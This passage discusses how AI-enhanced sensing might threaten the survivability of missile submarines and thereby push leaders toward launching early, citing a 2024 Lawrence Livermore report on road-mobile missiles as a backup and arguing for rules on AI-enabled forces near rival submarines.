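A state can safely wait to launch only if its weapons would survive a first strike, and AI could make them less likely to survive. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might one day find missile submarines at sea. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argues for road-mobile land-based missiles as a backup against this threat. A president who doubted that the submarines were safe would feel the same pressure to launch early that silo missiles create, and no procedure in the warning centre would remove it. Rules on how AI-enabled forces behave around the other side's submarines may therefore protect the human decision as much as rules for the command post do.
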